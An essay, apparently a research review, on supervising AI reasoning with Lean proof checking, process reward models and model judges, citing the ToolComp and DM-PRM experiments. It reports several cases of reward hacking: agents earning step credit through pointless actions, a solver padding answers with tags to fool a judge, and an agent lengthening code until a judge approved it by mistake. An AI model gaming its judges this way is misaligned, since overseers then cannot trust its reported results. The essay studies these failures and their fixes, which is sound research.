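The main weakness is the translation of the problem into Lean. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the Lean version doesn't require the two numbers to be prime, a model can prove it in one line, and Lean will correctly accept this proof of the wrong statement. Someone still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement, though these are usually a small part of the code.

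A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, didn't match the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably correct either way, but a supervisor who read the paper would have studied one argument while Lean checked another. A chain of thought that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer poses a similar problem.

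Formal checking can also delay a result. OpenAI's models wrote a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, on 9 September 2026. In a statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the company says it postponed release until it completed the Lean version on 16 October. The check took up to 37 days, which in Leike's terms is a tax in time, but it didn't reduce capability because the models had already written the proof.

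### Choosing among attempts to use tools

Formal tools can't check most of what an agent does. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested learned reward models on 485 questions that need several tools in sequence, such as a web search, a stock-price lookup and a short program. One question is whether countries that eat more meat have more heart attacks, and answering it requires finding two sets of figures and fitting a line to them.

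A small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, attempted each question 50 times. Each reward model then chose the attempt it rated best from 30 selected at random. The PRM chose a correct attempt for 42.7 per cent of questions and the ORM for 23.9 per cent. When the attempts came from a version of Llama trained on good examples, the PRM scored 60.3 per cent, 11 percentage points more than the ORM. GPT-4o labelled the steps in the training data, so these gains didn't require human labels.

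The lead was largest on the hardest questions, which took 9 to 12 tool calls. If supervising reasoning reduced capability more on harder tasks, the lead should have been smallest there. But there were only 62 such questions, and Nath and colleagues didn't use the reward models for reinforcement learning.

The result also depends heavily on how they combined the step scores.

| How the PRM's step scores became one score | Correct choices |
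|---|---|
| Highest step | 60.3% |
| Average | 25.7% |
| Lowest step | 23.7% |
| Product | 23.1% |

The PRM would have done far worse than the ORM if its step scores had been combined in any way other than taking the highest. Suppose one agent misspells a search term, corrects it and finds the answer, with step scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.95. Another makes two unremarkable searches that score 0.6 each and gives a wrong answer. Ranking the attempts by their highest score picks the correct one, while ranking by the lowest picks the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues had good results from training on the lowest score in arithmetic, where one wrong line usually spoils the answer. An agent can often recover from a mistake, so judging it by its worst step rejects good attempts.

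But using only the highest step score ignores everything else the agent did. The best-scoring step tended to come late in an attempt, when the PRM has most of the information needed to tell whether the answer will be right, so the winning PRM was scoring something close to the outcome. Ignoring the other steps is harmless when the tools only look things up and calculate, but a supervisor who cares about the process wouldn't want one excellent step to make up for sending a customer's data to the wrong address.

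*ToolComp* also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a PRM loses when it scores an action before the result is known. The best PRM's accuracy was 60.3 per cent with each tool's output and 55.4 per cent without it. PRMs that scored the parts of a step separately did worse, at 49.5 per cent with the output and 45.7 per cent without it, which is about the ORM's level or below. Nath and colleagues picked their best method using the same questions, so its 11-point lead is probably somewhat overstated.

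### Step credit during an agent's training

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, went further and trained agents with step scores. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent reads text descriptions of rooms and has up to 50 actions to complete a household task, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. In both, the outcome reward comes only from success at the end.

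That leaves a weak agent with little to learn from, because GRPO provides no training signal on a task when every attempt in the group fails. The untrained model solved 7.6 per cent of the household tasks. At that rate, it would fail all eight attempts at a task with probability $0.924^8$, or 53 per cent. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 household tasks and 14 of the 16 shopping tasks.

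The new method, DM-PRM, sends the record of an attempt to a commercial "decision model", which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each action, the question is whether it made progress towards the task. If the answer for step $k$ is $p_k$, the step's credit is

$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for all steps in the eight attempts. The researchers add this credit, times a weight, to whatever the ordinary training method assigns. An agent that fails after opening the fridge and taking the potato it needs now gets some credit for those actions.

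The table shows success rates without and with the step scores. Two of the training methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, already give separate credit to individual steps, but they base it on outcomes. When several attempts pass through the same situation, these methods compare the agent's actions there by how the attempts ended.

| Training method | Household tasks, familiar rooms | Household tasks, new rooms | Shopping |
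|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

Adding the step scores to GRPO raised success by 24 points in familiar rooms, 29 in new ones and 13 in the shop. The agents also behaved more sensibly. In one test, they had to put a hot cup in a cabinet in a room they had never seen. The agent trained with step scores finished in nine actions. The one trained with GRPO alone found a cup late and carried it around without heating it, and GiGPO's agent kept moving among the same six places until it ran out of actions.

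GiGPO alone was 20 points better than GRPO in familiar rooms, and GraphGPO alone did slightly better in the shop than GRPO with step scores. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore seems to come from better credit assignment, which developers can get without judging any step. Compared with the stronger methods, step scores added 2 to 7 points, and a 2-point gain on the 500 shopping tests could easily be chance.

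This isn't pure process supervision either, because the outcome reward remained in place throughout and the decision model could see from the last line of the record whether the attempt had succeeded. Fan, Zheng and colleagues found that the kind of action explained the scores much better than success or failure did, so the model wasn't just repeating the result. Still, it scored actions with hindsight, which one-step approval rules out.

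Scoring cost under 20 dollars a run and took less than 2 per cent of the training time. The household agents also finished their tasks sooner, so their training took less time overall than with GRPO alone. The method did not visibly reduce accuracy or increase the computing needed on these tasks.

### Step rewards that made agents worse

The same experiments include some clear failures. In one, the researchers replaced the decision model with a simple rule that credited any valid action that changed something or produced new information. After 60 rounds of training, the agent solved 11 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37 per cent for GRPO with no step credit and 72 per cent with the decision model. It had learned to look around, check what it was carrying and examine objects, which earned credit without advancing the task. The researchers ran each version only once, but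 a gap this large is unlikely to be luck.

At first, the shopping agent learned to browse more and buy less, even though its steps were scored accurately. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score badly while its searches score well. Suppose searches average 0.8, purchases average 0.2, all steps together average 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0.2. A purchase that scores 0.4 is good for this agent, but it is below the overall average, so its credit is −0.5 and training makes it less likely. The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases, which gives the same purchase a credit of +1.

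Adding step scores to GiGPO also hurt performance on one of the longer types of household task, in which the agent had to move two objects. Success fell from 81 to 68 per cent, even though the overall average rose.

How much larger models would gain probably depends on how often they fail. An agent that succeeds half the time will fail eight attempts in a row only 0.4 per cent of the time, so it nearly always has a success to learn from. A much stronger agent given a project it almost never completes would rarely have one, like the small model in its first round. Step scores would then help most, provided that something could still judge the steps.

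### People, models and formal tools as tasks get harder

People are the slowest checkers. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages, and Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced of it before releasing it. At an hour a page, one reader would need about 29 working weeks. People can still come to understand a proof after its release. In November 2026, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and released 17 million lines of Lean with no readable account, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that within weeks the code had shrunk to 300,000 lines or fewer and leading mathematicians were starting to understand the proof. But a training run may need judgements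 of thousands of proofs a day, and people can't judge proofs this difficult that quickly.

Models can make up for some of their weakness at checking proofs by checking repeatedly. Suppose a verifier detects a subtle flaw 10 per cent of the time. If its checks are independent, 64 of them will catch the flaw at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or 99.9 per cent. If it detects the flaw 1 per cent of the time, that probability falls to 47 per cent, and a flaw it can never detect will pass however many times it checks. Repeated checking also makes good proofs more likely to be rejected. If each check raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, a perfect proof passes all 64 only 53 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier can reject these false alarms when labelling new proofs.

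In DeepSeek's experiments, the model's ability to check proofs kept up with its ability to write them. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proof, so finding a proof was the harder part. *ToolComp* is less encouraging about agents. When language models had to pick the better of two possible steps, most did worst between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through a task, where the next action depends on combining earlier results. That fits Byrnes's worry about auditors who lack context, although the models tested date from 2024.

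A model judge also has to resist being fooled by the system it is training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the answer check on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early, because the solver had learned to fill its answers with brackets and web-page tags. A training method that penalises unstable solutions largely prevented this. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly long code into its actions until the judge approved them by mistake, and an extra check on style stopped it. Both fixes worked against tricks that the researchers could see because they had other ways to measure success, which they wouldn't have in a project whose results are years away.

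Fatigue and flattery don't affect Lean's checking, and in principle it can check a million-line proof as reliably as a ten-line one. It is the only one of the three that clearly remains reliable as the work gets harder, but it can be used only where people can state exactly what they want. Some software tasks meet that condition, such as proving that a sorting program always returns its input in order. Whether an email moved a project forward has no formal definition, so developers still depend on a person or a model to judge questions like that.
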